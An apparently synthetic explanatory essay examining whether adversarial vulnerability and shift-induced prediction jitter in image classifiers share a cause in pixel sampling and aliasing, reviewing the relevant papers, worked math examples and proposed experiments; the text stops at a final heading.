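# Whether adversarial vulnerability and prediction jitter share a cause in how images are discretised

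## Two ways a small change can flip an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label for it, such as "golf ball" or "ostrich". Almost all classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings are learned from a large collection of example pictures. The network computes a score for each possible label, and the program returns the label with the highest score. These programs do very well on standard tests, but a change that no viewer would notice can alter the label. This happens in two different situations.

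Jitter is a change in a model's output caused by a small, unplanned change in its input, such as when the camera moves by a pixel, the next video frame arrives, or somebody saves the file in another format. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker chooses in order to make the model wrong. One argument is that both arise from converting a continuous scene into discrete pixels, features and labels; *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (Turnbull and Čevora, 2023) attributes the instability to how the field formulates its problem.

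### A golf ball and an ostrich

Shifman and Weiss (2024) demonstrated jitter in *Lost in Translation* using a photograph of a golf ball, 256 pixels on a side. They cut 32 crops from it, each 224 pixels square, that differed only in horizontal position and all showed the whole ball. They ran each crop through DINOv2, a vision model trained on a very large collection of images, and plotted the probability of "golf ball". The curve rose and fell steeply within a few pixels when it should have stayed flat, even between crops that a person can barely tell apart.

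A small change to a picture can also flip the answer of a model that answers questions about pictures. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes", but after they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, it answered "no".

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the attack, the older of the two discoveries, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started from photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classified correctly. For each photograph x, they used an optimiser to search for the change r of smallest length that would make AlexNet give x + r a label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The altered photographs look like the originals, but AlexNet labelled all the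 ones printed in the paper "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

The direction of such a change matters much more than its size. On pictures of handwritten digits, the same researchers added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Perturbations from the optimiser, roughly one-sixteenth as large, reduced accuracy to zero. Jitter involves no such search, as Azulay and Weiss (2018) stress in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* Their test applies the same one-pixel change to every image and counts how often the label changes.

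The two changes are also small in different senses. Shifting a picture by one pixel doesn't noticeably move anything, but it changes individual pixels along an edge between black and white from 0 to 255. The ostrich perturbation leaves every edge in place and changes the brightness of many pixels by only a step or two, so pixel by pixel it is a much smaller change than the shift.

### From scene to label

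The scene reaches a camera as a continuous pattern of light, with a brightness at every point. The sensor is a grid of cells, and each cell gathers the light that falls on it and records one number. Recording a continuous signal at a limited set of points is called sampling, and it makes position discrete. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) observes that a smoothly moving camera will rarely shift the scene by a whole number of cells, so most real shifts include a fraction of a cell.

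The camera then rounds each number to one of a fixed set of levels, usually 256. This step, called quantisation, makes brightness discrete. Rounding can interfere with an attack. For example, an optimiser that works with real numbers may raise a pixel by 0.3 of a level, but saving the image to a file erases the change. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) reviews 35 earlier works and finds 29 of them affected by this problem.

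Software then resizes the picture, commonly to 256 pixels a side, and crops it to the dimensions the network expects, commonly 224. Resizing samples the picture again, from one grid onto another.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image grid. Each filter produces a map of how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, is present at each position. A nonlinearity follows, typically the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every few layers the network also downsamples, for example by keeping only every second position (a "stride" of two). The values in these maps are effectively real numbers, but their positions lie on an increasingly coarse grid. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks Azulay and Weiss studied, the strides multiply to 60, so the output can be expected to stay exactly the same for only one in 60², or 3,600, of the possible shifts.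 Vision transformers, the other common design, first cut the image into square patches. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, note that this is algebraically a convolution whose stride is the width of a patch.

The last layers combine the features into one score per label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Every value computed up to this point varies continuously with the pixels. The classifier then picks the label with the highest score. Labels are discrete, so the output can only jump from "golf ball" to its nearest competitor.

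### Sampling and aliasing

The sampling theorem gives the condition under which a row of samples is enough. Take a signal along a line, such as the brightness along one row of a picture, and treat it as a sum of waves. If it contains no wave of frequency B or higher, samples spaced T = 1/(2B) apart determine it everywhere, including between the samples:

x(t) = Σₙ x(nT) · sinc((t − nT)/T), where sinc(u) = sin(πu)/(πu).

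A grid can represent waves of up to half a cycle per sample, a limit called the Nyquist frequency. If an image contains only frequencies below this limit, a shift loses no information, because the recorded samples are enough to compute exactly what the camera would have recorded a third of a pixel to the left.

Waves above the limit are recorded as slower waves, so detail too fine for the grid appears as a false coarse pattern. This is called aliasing. For example, if a striped shirt has 0.9 stripes per pixel, its record is identical to that of broad stripes repeating every ten pixels, because cos(2π · 0.9n) equals cos(2π · 0.1n) at whole-numbered pixels n. If the camera then moves by a tenth of a pixel, the false stripes move by nine-tenths of a pixel in the opposite direction to the real ones, because cos(2π · 0.9(n + δ)) = cos(2π · 0.1(n − 9δ)). Aliasing can therefore magnify small motions,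 which makes it a plausible cause of jitter.

The same thing can happen at each downsampling layer. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a feature responds only when some part of an object is exactly at the centre of its window. With a stride of two, the feature map registers the part when it is centred on an even pixel and misses it when it is centred on an odd one. The textbook remedy is anti-aliasing, which removes detail too fine for the next grid, usually by blurring, before sampling. This only partly works in a network because the sharp corner in the ReLU creates new frequencies with no upper limit, as Michaeli and colleagues point out, and some of these alias immediately on whatever grid the layer uses.

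### How researchers measure the two failures

Researchers commonly measure jitter under shifts in two ways. Consistency is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after a random shift. Worst-case shift accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every shift in a stated set. The two can differ widely. For XCiT-Nano, a small transformer with 70.4% accuracy on unshifted images, Michaeli and Soudry report a consistency of 83.7% and a worst-case shift accuracy of 50.9% over shifts of up to six pixels in each direction.

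The names of these measures can mislead. Michaeli and Soudry call their worst-case figure "adversarial accuracy", although their adversary can only shift the image. Shifman and Weiss's "adversarial robustness" counts labels that stay the same under every shift, whether or not they are correct, so a classifier that labelled every image "cat" would score 100%. The treatment of the border also matters. A circular shift moves the pixels that leave one side to the other, which is convenient for proofs but doesn't happen in a camera. A realistic shift loses those pixels and brings in new ones, as turning a camera does.

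An attack's budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. An L∞ budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, and an L2 budget limits the total Euclidean length of the change. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives the usual settings on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. For CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, they are an L∞ budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, the standard large collection, the usual setting is an L∞ budget of 4/255. The two kinds of budget are hard to compare by eye. For example, changing all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel colour image by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 6.

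Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack and a stated limit on the size of the change. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), grew out of a one-step method from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The one-step method computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the model's error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. They used it to change the label GoogLeNet gave a photograph, with an ε of 0.007, which is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. PGD takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the limit. The forum post *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* describes both methods.

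An attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so robust accuracy is an upper estimate that a stronger attack lowers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a transformer with 79.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, 55.6% under PGD at a budget of 4/255, and 53.1% at the same budget under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly label pictures that an attacker has perturbed. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version on handwritten digits to cut a network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%.

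### Four things that "discontinuous" can mean

Szegedy and colleagues described the mappings that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". The phrase is loose, and people use "discontinuous" for at least four properties. An argument for one of these properties does not necessarily apply to the others.

A classifier's output has a true jump, or discontinuity, if arbitrarily small changes to the input can change the output by a fixed amount. If the label is "yes" for scores above 0.5 and "no" otherwise, it flips between 0.4999999 and 0.5000001, and it would still flip if the scores on either side were even closer to 0.5. Any division of a continuous space into labels has such a boundary, so a jump in the label is unavoidable and, taken alone, not very informative. Turnbull and Čevora call this formal instability and accept that it does no harm so long as few images lie near the boundary. An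 actual image file can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because the smallest possible edit is one level in one pixel. It is therefore worth asking about true jumps only for the scores, treated as functions of real-valued pixels.

Steepness is how much a continuous function can change per unit of input change. The function f(x) = 1000x turns a change of 0.001 into a change of 1 and never jumps. The Lipschitz constant L is an upper bound on steepness: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. The usual building blocks, including the ReLU, max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each window) and softmax, all have a finite L (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018). The scores are therefore continuous, and the famous phrase is wrong if taken literally. Szegedy and colleagues themselves computed bounds for AlexNet's eight main layers, between 2.75 and 11 each, which multiply to roughly 790,000.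 The scores may be very steep, but this calculation does not show that they are. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a small bound would rule out adversarial perturbations, while a large one does not prove that they exist. Benjamin L. (2023), in *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance*, adds that a strictly continuous network may still learn to approximate a discontinuous function.

Aliasing makes a network's output depend on an image's position on the pixel grid. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a simple example. Max-pooling with a stride of two keeps the larger number of each successive pair, so it turns the signal [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1] into [0,1,0,1]. If the signal is shifted by one step, the result is [1,1,1,1]. Max-pooling never increases the distance between two inputs, so a jump or steep slope in the function can't explain the difference.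 The output changed a lot because the shift changed four of the eight input numbers by the full range from 0 to 1. The change is small only to a viewer, who recognises the same stripes slightly moved.

The margin is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the predicted label changes, and it can be small even where the function changes slowly. With f(x) = x and a threshold at 0.5, an image at 0.499 has a margin of 0.001 on a slope of 1. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) shows that if the top two scores differ by δ, and L is the Lipschitz constant in the neighbourhood of the image, then no perturbation shorter than δ/(√2 · L) can change the label. With δ = 1 and L = 10, the margin is at least about 0.07. Halving δ reduces this guarantee as much as doubling L. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*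 (2023) describes how adversarial perturbations can arise in systems without large gradients, so a successful attack is not by itself evidence that the function is steep.

A flipped label looks the same in either case, so Azulay and Weiss also record how far the probability moved, which helps to separate near-ties from large swings. For the butterfly question, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the probability swung widely from one offset to the next, whereas in a near-tie it would have stayed around 0.5.

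## The argument for a common cause and how far its proofs reach

The simplest case of one fault producing both failures is a row of pixels that alternates slightly above and below grey: +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε and so on. If ε is one or two of the 256 brightness levels, a viewer sees plain grey. A layer with a stride of two keeps every other pixel, starting with the first, so it outputs +ε, +ε, +ε, which is slightly too bright everywhere. If the camera moves by one pixel, the layer keeps the other half of the pattern and outputs −ε, −ε, −ε.

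Suppose a later layer adds up 100 of these surviving values. The sum is +100ε before the camera moves and −100ε afterwards, although the average brightness of the full row is zero both times. A label that depends on this sum can flip when the camera moves by a pixel, which is jitter. Someone who knows which pixels survive can also create an adversarial perturbation by adding the pattern to a photograph, with whichever sign moves the sum towards a wrong label.

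Blurring the image before sampling removes the fault. If the layer replaces each pixel with a weighted average, giving the pixel a weight of 1/2 and its left and right neighbours 1/4 each, a +ε pixel becomes −ε/4 + ε/2 − ε/4 = 0, and a −ε pixel also becomes zero. The pattern is then gone when the layer samples, so a shift makes no difference.

The output in this example changes continuously, though. Keeping every second pixel is a linear map, so the output shrinks to zero in proportion to ε. The map also doesn't amplify differences, since the original and shifted rows differ by 2ε at every pixel and so do their outputs. The change is abrupt only compared with what a viewer sees, which is the same grey in both rows.

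The example also supports the two halves of the argument unequally. Blurring ends the jitter completely, but it does less about the attack. Let the sum run over M surviving values. Without the blur, an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can move the sum by Mε, by changing every surviving pixel by ε. With the blur, each of the 2M original pixels has a weight of 1/2 in the sum, and the attacker can again move it by Mε, this time by brightening the whole row. The blur has only forced the attacker to use a change in overall brightness instead of a fine texture. Under an L2 budget the blur does help, and cuts the largest possible effect by a factor of √2 in a row and of 2 in a two-dimensional picture. (A later layer that subtracts some values from their neighbours, instead of adding them all, benefits more.)

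Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, construct a two-dimensional version. Their toy system computes how brightness changes from left to right and keeps only the pixels in even rows and even columns, which is one pixel in four. Adding a fine pattern with an ε of 16/255 completely changes the output, though people don't notice the pattern. The attacker needs to control only the pixels that are kept, and can set the other three-quarters to whatever hides the change best. Attacks that an optimiser finds on real networks also look like faint, fine noise and drastically change the feature maps. The researchers infer from this resemblance that such attacks plausibly exploit aliasing "in part". The toy system proves that aliasing can be enough for an attack, but not that attacks on trained networks use it.

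### The three premises

The general argument for a common cause has three premises.

1. Turning a scene into pixels, features and labels makes the representation change abruptly in some places, so that two inputs a viewer can hardly tell apart end up far apart.
2. Ordinary small changes, such as a one-pixel shift or a new encoding of the file, run into these places by chance. The result is jitter.
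3. An attacker finds the same places by searching for them. The result is an adversarial perturbation.

If all three premises are true, the failures differ only in how the change to the image comes about. Most of the doubt concerns the word "same" in the third. An attacker can change pixel values in any combination, but camera movements produce only a few of these combinations. A network's output could easily change abruptly for combinations that no camera movement produces.

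The third premise is true by definition for attacks that only shift the image. Michaeli and colleagues point out that a network without shift invariance is vulnerable to these attacks, even if the attacker knows nothing about its internals. They cite earlier work in which such attacks lowered accuracy by more than 20%. The attacker searches through the same changes that cause jitter, whereas the usual attacks add faint noise within a budget.

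The first premise also combines several premises, because sampling, quantisation and the choice of a label are different operations. The alternating pattern concerns only sampling. Quantisation can have the opposite effect, because its output stays constant between jumps and so absorbs small changes. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) analyses a defence that uses this effect by rounding pixels to a small set of values. If the set is too small, pictures of different classes become identical, but if it is large, neighbouring values are so close that an attacker can easily push a pixel from one to the next.

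For sampling and jitter, part of the argument has a proof. Azulay and Weiss consider a feature map r whose values between the grid points can be recovered by interpolation:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the grid points and B is a fixed interpolating function. By the sampling theorem, the map can be interpolated this way if it contains no detail too fine for the grid. Summing both sides over all positions x gives Σₓ r(x) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ), where K is a constant. The sum on the left doesn't change when the picture shifts, so neither does the sum over the grid points. Many networks base their label on such totals, one for each feature. Without aliasing, these totals would be free of jitter, apart from effects at the borders.

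The condition is hard to meet in a real network. In an example from the same paper, a feature map has a single active position. After a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and a stride of two, the result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on where that position was. Both add up to 8, as the proof requires. But if a ReLU with a threshold of 5 follows, it sets the whole first version to zero and leaves the 6 in the second, so the totals are no longer equal.

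There is no equivalent proof for adversarial attacks. The theorem applies to an image and shifted copies of it, and an image with added noise is not a shifted copy.

### The boundary that every classifier has

Turnbull and Čevora try to prove the much broader claim that instability follows from the task itself, whatever the network. They think it can arise in the space of input images, in the features the network extracts, and in the step from features to labels. Their one real theorem is about the last of these.

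In this argument, a classifier is stable if every image has some neighbourhood, however small, in which all images get the same label. Suppose a classifier with the labels "cat" and "dog" is stable. Then every cat image lies inside a small ball of cat images, which makes the set of cat images open, and the set of dog images is open for the same reason. The two sets don't overlap and together fill the whole space. But a connected space, one that is all in one piece, can't be the union of two non-empty open sets that don't overlap, so one of the sets must be empty. A stable classifier on a connected space therefore gives every image the same label, which means any useful classifier on such a space has unstable points.

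The space of images with real-valued pixels between 0 and 1 is connected, because a linear fade connects any image to any other. The label has to change somewhere in the fade from a cat photograph to a dog photograph, and images with different labels lie arbitrarily close together around that point.

The proof in the appendix is correct, but the body of the paper mistakenly has "compact" where it should have "connected". Compactness is not enough, because the union of the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3] is compact, and a classifier that labels everything in the first interval "cat" and everything in the second "dog" is perfectly stable on it.

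A bigger problem for the common-cause argument is that the theorem assumes a continuous space of images. Only the labels are discrete, so the result has nothing to do with pixels. On image files, every classifier is stable by this definition, because a small enough neighbourhood of a file contains only that file. A weaker result still holds for files. If someone edits a cat file into a dog file by changing one pixel by one level at a time, some single edit changes the label.

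The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, which would still have to switch from "cat" to "dog" somewhere in the fade. Vulnerability to attack depends on the margin, which the theorem doesn't restrict. In an example from *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019), the data are two points with different labels, and the classifier divides the space halfway between them. The output jumps at the dividing line, so its slope there is infinite, yet each point is safe from any perturbation shorter than half the distance to the other.

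The classes in standard image collections are easily far enough apart to allow such a boundary. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched each of four collections for the closest pair of training images with different labels, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel.

| Collection | Usual L∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes | Distance ÷ budget |
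|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In all four datasets, the distance is at least twice the attack budget, so a classifier can resist every attack within that budget.

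Yang and colleagues also construct a classifier that does this, assuming any two classes are at least 2r apart. For each class, it divides the distance from the image to the nearest member of the class by r, then picks the class with the lowest score. A cat image scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. A perturbation shorter than r changes each score by less than 1, so "cat" still scores lowest. On CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, or 27 brightness levels, more than three times the usual perturbation limit of 8. The classifier still has unstable points, as topology requires, but they all lie in the empty space between the classes.

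Although such a classifier exists, a network may not be able to learn it from a limited number of pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number of training examples, there are families of two-label problems in which every problem has a perfectly robust classifier, but every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51% on average, hardly better than guessing. This holds even though a simple learning method finds a classifier that is always right on unperturbed data. The problems are artificial, but if adversarial perturbations turn out to be unavoidable in practice, limited data is a more likely reason than the existence of a boundary.

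Turnbull and Čevora's argument about the input space starts from symmetry. A shifted cat is still a cat, so every cat picture brings with it a large set of shifted copies that must all have the same label. A dog picture may lie closer to one of these copies than to the original. That's true, but it only shows that the nearest cat is no farther away than it would be without the copies. It doesn't show that it is close, and the distances in the table suggest otherwise. (They also expect higher resolution to make instability rarer, whereas *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that vulnerability gets worse as resolution rises.)

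### Four filters and a tie

For the features, the paper gives a demonstration instead of a theorem. Turnbull and Čevora take points (x, y) in a unit square, which can be thought of as two-pixel images, and four filters: (1/4, 3/4), (1/3, 2/3), (1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 1/3). They colour each point according to the filter nearest to it in L1 distance, the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance. In parts of the square the colours are finely mixed, like static. They call such a part a "true unstable region", meaning that every neighbourhood of a point in it contains points of another colour.

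At the point (0.9, 0.8), the four distances are:

- to (1/2, 1/2): 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7
- to (2/3, 1/3): 0.2333… + 0.4666… = 0.7
- to (1/3, 2/3): 0.5666… + 0.1333… = 0.7
- to (1/4, 3/4): 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.7

All four filters tie at (0.9, 0.8) because they lie on the line x + y = 1. Each has the form (a, 1 − a), so its distance from a point (x, y) is |a − x| + |a − (1 − y)|, which is the distance from a to x plus the distance from a to 1 − y. For any a between x and 1 − y, this total equals the gap between them. At (0.9, 0.8), x is 0.9 and 1 − y is 0.2. The filters' values of a are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which all lie in between, so each distance is 0.7. At least two filters tie exactly for first place over 19/36 of the square, or about 53%.

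Geometers know this as a peculiarity of L1, or Manhattan, distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, the points equally far from two given points form a line, which has no area. Byrne, Fekete and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Location Problems*, show that with Manhattan distance the equally distant points can fill whole regions when the two given points differ by the same amount horizontally as vertically. Any two points on the line x + y = 1 differ in this way. Moving one filter slightly off the line would turn its ties with the other three into ordinary thin boundaries.

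A computer can't store 2/3 or 0.9 exactly, so distances that should be equal can differ in the last digit. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the distance from (0.9, 0.8) comes out as 0.7000000000000001 for three of the filters and 0.7000000000000002 for (2/3, 1/3). At a neighbouring point the rounding errors are different, and another filter may win, which produces the static in the picture.

A mixture of this kind is impossible in exact arithmetic. If one filter is nearest by a gap g, then moving the point by less than g/2 changes each distance by less than g/2, and the same filter is still nearest. So every point with a single nearest filter is surrounded by points with the same nearest filter, and two such regions can't be interleaved at every scale. Rounding can decide the outcome only where two distances agree to about sixteen digits, which happens over half the square because of where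 these filters lie.

The description of the method is also inconsistent. The picture's caption gives the smallest L1 distance as the rule, but the text gives the largest dot product, the multiply-and-add operation that networks use. The dot product of (x, y) with (a, 1 − a) is y + a(x − y), so the filter with the largest a, (2/3, 1/3), wins when x > y, and the filter with the smallest a, (1/4, 3/4), wins when y > x. Under the dot-product rule, the square would be two solid halves divided by the line x = y, with no static.

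### Max-pooling and softmax

Turnbull and Čevora also argue that max-pooling creates the same kind of irregularity, so that most convolutional networks tend towards high instability. Max-pooling does have kinks, points where the slope of its output changes suddenly but the value doesn't jump. For example, if one input rises steadily while the other stays at 0.5, the maximum stays at 0.5 until the first input reaches that value, then rises with it.

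The picture of the four filters shows which filter wins, and the winner can change abruptly. But max-pooling passes on the winning value. If the inputs change from 0.501 and 0.500 to 0.500 and 0.501, the winner changes but the output stays at 0.501. Even in the part of the picture that looks like static, the smallest distance is |x + y − 1| (up to rounding), which varies smoothly across the region.

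Their point about softmax fails for a similar reason. They write that softmax approaches the behaviour in the picture as its temperature increases. The temperature T is usually defined as the number that divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities, and with that definition softmax approaches this behaviour as T decreases. For two labels with scores of 1.0 and 1.1, the higher score gets a probability of 52.5% at T = 1 and 99.995% at T = 0.01. Lowering T makes softmax steeper, but it has no jump at any temperature above zero.

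Max-pooling causes jitter through sampling. Zhang separates it into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, so its output shifts with the picture. The second keeps only every second result, which breaks that correspondence. For the striped signal that gave [0, 1, 0, 1] before a one-step shift and [1, 1, 1, 1] after it, a blur with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 between the two steps changes the outputs to [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75]. The largest difference between them falls from 1 to 0.25. The kink in the maximum matters indirectly because, like the kink in a ReLU, it creates fine detail that the next sampling step can alias. The first premise is therefore right that max-pooling causes jitter, but the mechanism involves no discontinuity.

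### Maps between spaces of different dimension

Benjamin L. gives another reason why networks might have to be abrupt. A classifier turns an image with hundreds or thousands of values into a much shorter list of scores. The argument starts from the classical theorem that no continuous function matches the points of two spaces of different dimension one to one, leaving none out. Two crossing curves in a plane show why this is true for a plane and a line. A continuous one-to-one function sends the first curve to an interval of the line, with the crossing point inside it. All the other points of the second curve have to land outside that interval, so the function breaks the second curve at the crossing.

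According to the argument, trained classifiers are close to such one-to-one functions because they give different scores to different images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the scores of any two images in the dataset were at least 0.85 apart in L1 distance. Adversarial perturbations would then be "approximate discontinuities" that the change of dimension forces on the network.

The theorem is true, but the measurement is not enough to support the argument. A function can give every picture in a finite collection a different score without being steep. For example, dropping the second coordinate of the points (0.1, 0.7), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.5) gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. These results are all different, although the dimension has fallen from two to one and the map never increases a distance. Almost any projection does the same for any finite set of points. The theorem applies only to functions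 that are one-to-one on the whole space, and Benjamin L. accepts that networks are continuous and not one-to-one there. The argument therefore depends on the word "approximate", which the paper explains as a sliding scale on which a network that separates its outputs more counts as closer to one-to-one. However, no theorem connects a position on this scale to a minimum steepness.

The paper's stronger claim, that a one-to-one matching of a plane with a line is continuous nowhere, is false. One can divide the plane into rings that shrink towards a point, and the line into pieces that shrink towards zero. Each ring has as many points as each piece, so one can match the points of each ring with those of the corresponding piece in any order, and match the central point with zero. Points close to the centre then land close to zero, so the matching is continuous at the centre.

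The experiments divide how far the output moves after a small step in the attacker's direction by how far it moves after a step of the same size in a random direction. For autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, this ratio was higher when the data had to pass through a narrower middle layer. That fits the theory, but a high ratio doesn't require anything close to a discontinuity. An average of 784 pixels, the number in a small test picture, has a ratio of about 28 however small the step, because random changes mostly cancel in an average while an attacker's changes all add up.

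The paper's most informative comparison is between trained and untrained versions of the same network, the generator of a GAN, which learns to turn lists of 100 numbers into pictures. The generator had a very high ratio after training but hardly any excess before it. Its dimensions were the same both times, so they can't have forced the steepness, and the paper attributes the difference to training.

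Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, hold almost the opposite view, that networks fail because they are continuous and the ideal robust classifier isn't. They prove that in some spaces with holes, classifiers that each work well in one region can't always be joined into one continuous function. The cube of possible pixel values has no holes. However it is divided into a cat region and a dog region, the distance to the dog region minus the distance to the cat region is a continuous function that is positive inside the cat region, negative inside the dog region, and never steeper than 2. Barati and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that real tasks have the kind of boundary that prevents a continuous join. They report that two networks trained on separate sets of pictures can beat a single network trained on both sets,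 but this may only mean that it is hard to train one network on both.

### Three predictions

The proofs show that every classifier has a boundary somewhere, that aliasing can cause jitter, and that a system with aliasing can be open to an attack that uses it. They don't establish a common cause, because whether attacks on trained networks depend on the same fault as jitter is an empirical question. The three premises do lead to predictions that could turn out false.

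If one fault causes both failures, removing it should reduce both. The direct test is to change only how a network downsamples, retrain it, and measure its consistency and robust accuracy. If consistency rises but robust accuracy stays the same, aliasing explains only the jitter. Blurring also discards detail that an attacker might have used without aliasing, so a good test includes a control network that blurs equally in places where no downsampling follows. The calculations at the start of this section also suggest that removing aliasing should help more against L2-bounded attacks than against L∞-bounded ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba report a difference in this direction when they combine anti-aliasing with adversarial training.

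If the two problems share a cause, models that jitter less should also resist attacks better, which researchers can check by comparing existing models. A positive result would be weaker evidence than a successful intervention, because better training could improve stability and robustness for unrelated reasons. A negative result would be more informative, and a rival theory predicts one. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proves, for a simple example, that making a network invariant to circular shifts can leave it more open to attack.

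The last prediction is that attacks and jitter depend on the same components of the image. A stride-two layer applied directly to the pixels turns only frequencies above a quarter of a cycle per pixel into false patterns. An attack that exploits these patterns must therefore contain such frequencies, and should stop working if a filter removes them. Deeper layers have coarser grids, which lowers the threshold, so the test has to cover a range of frequencies.

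*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) shows how to do this, using models that answer questions about images. It adds random noise restricted to slow waves, to fast waves, or to neither, at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255, and counts how often the answer flips. The flip rate was around 50% in every band, even with only slow waves, so these models, at least, are not sensitive only to fine detail. However, the experiment tested only random noise. A full test would have to apply the same filters to both attacks and shifts on the same model.

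## Theory and tests: what recording a scene as pixels does

The argument for a common cause starts with how a camera records a scene, before any network processes the image. A single moving edge is enough to test whether that recording is discontinuous.

### A moving edge

Take a greyscale picture 224 pixels on a side, where black is 0 and white is 1. The left part has a brightness of 0.25 and the right part 0.75, with a sharp vertical edge between them. Each pixel records the average brightness over its area. The edge starts exactly between two columns of pixels and moves right by δ pixels, where δ is at most 1. The dark part now covers a fraction δ of every pixel in one column, so those 224 pixels each fall by 0.5δ, and no other pixel changes. The L2 length of the change is

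√(224 · (0.5δ)²) = 0.5 · δ · √224 ≈ 7.5δ.

A movement of a tenth of a pixel changes the picture by about 0.75, and a movement of a whole pixel changes it by 7.5. The change shrinks to zero along with the movement, so the recording is continuous, but it is steep. (If the edge starts inside a column and crosses into the next, the length is smaller by a factor of up to √2.)

The recording is continuous because each pixel averages the brightness across its area. If each pixel recorded only the brightness at its centre, nothing would change until the edge reached the centres of a column, and then all 224 pixels would switch from 0.75 to 0.25 at once, a true jump of length 7.5. Averaging does not remove aliasing, so a continuous recording can still be aliased. The shirt with 0.9 stripes per pixel keeps about 11% of its contrast after averaging, and these faint stripes still show up as false broad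 ones.

Beyond one pixel, the change grows more slowly. Each further pixel of movement alters a new column and leaves the earlier changes in place, so the squares of the changes' lengths add up. After k whole pixels, the total change has length 7.5 · √k, which is 15 for four pixels and 30 for sixteen.

This square root is the pixel version of a result from Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*. They treat an image with unlimited resolution as a single point in the space of all images, so a moving object traces a curve through that space. If the object has sharp edges, the distance between two nearby images shrinks no faster than the square root of the movement. A movement 100 times smaller still produces at least a tenth of the change, so the change per unit of movement grows without limit as the movement shrinks. The curve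 is continuous but nowhere differentiable, meaning it has no slope at any point.

The direction of the curve also keeps changing as the image is blurred less. Wakin and colleagues blurred a moving disk and computed the direction in which its image changes. Halving the blur turned this direction by about 26.6°, and once the blur is small, the formula gives the same angle for every further halving.

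Pixels limit how steeply the picture can change with movement, because the change is proportional to the movement when the movement is smaller than one pixel. A recorded picture therefore changes less steeply than the scene does, whereas the first premise of the common-cause argument needs it to change more steeply. The limit rises with resolution. Quadrupling the number of pixels per side doubles the steepest slope, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel against movement as a fraction of the picture's width.

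Blur lowers the upper limit. If the lens spreads the edge evenly over four pixels, a small movement changes about four columns, each by a quarter as much, and the total length halves. *A geometric approach to multi-view compressive imaging* (2012) gives the general rule that smoother images trace a smoother curve.

The grid also preserves information about movements much smaller than a pixel. Wakin and colleagues drew a disk on a 256-pixel grid, set each pixel to the share of its area that the disk covered, and ran a program to find the disk's position. The program started from a guess that was 39 pixels off in one direction and 49 in the other, and finished less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel off. With added noise twice as strong as the contrast between the disk and its background, the error was still under a third of a pixel. The pixel values therefore contained the disk's position to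 within a fraction of a pixel, although the program recovered it by fitting a model of the disk, which a classifier lacks.

### Harmless shifts are longer than successful attacks

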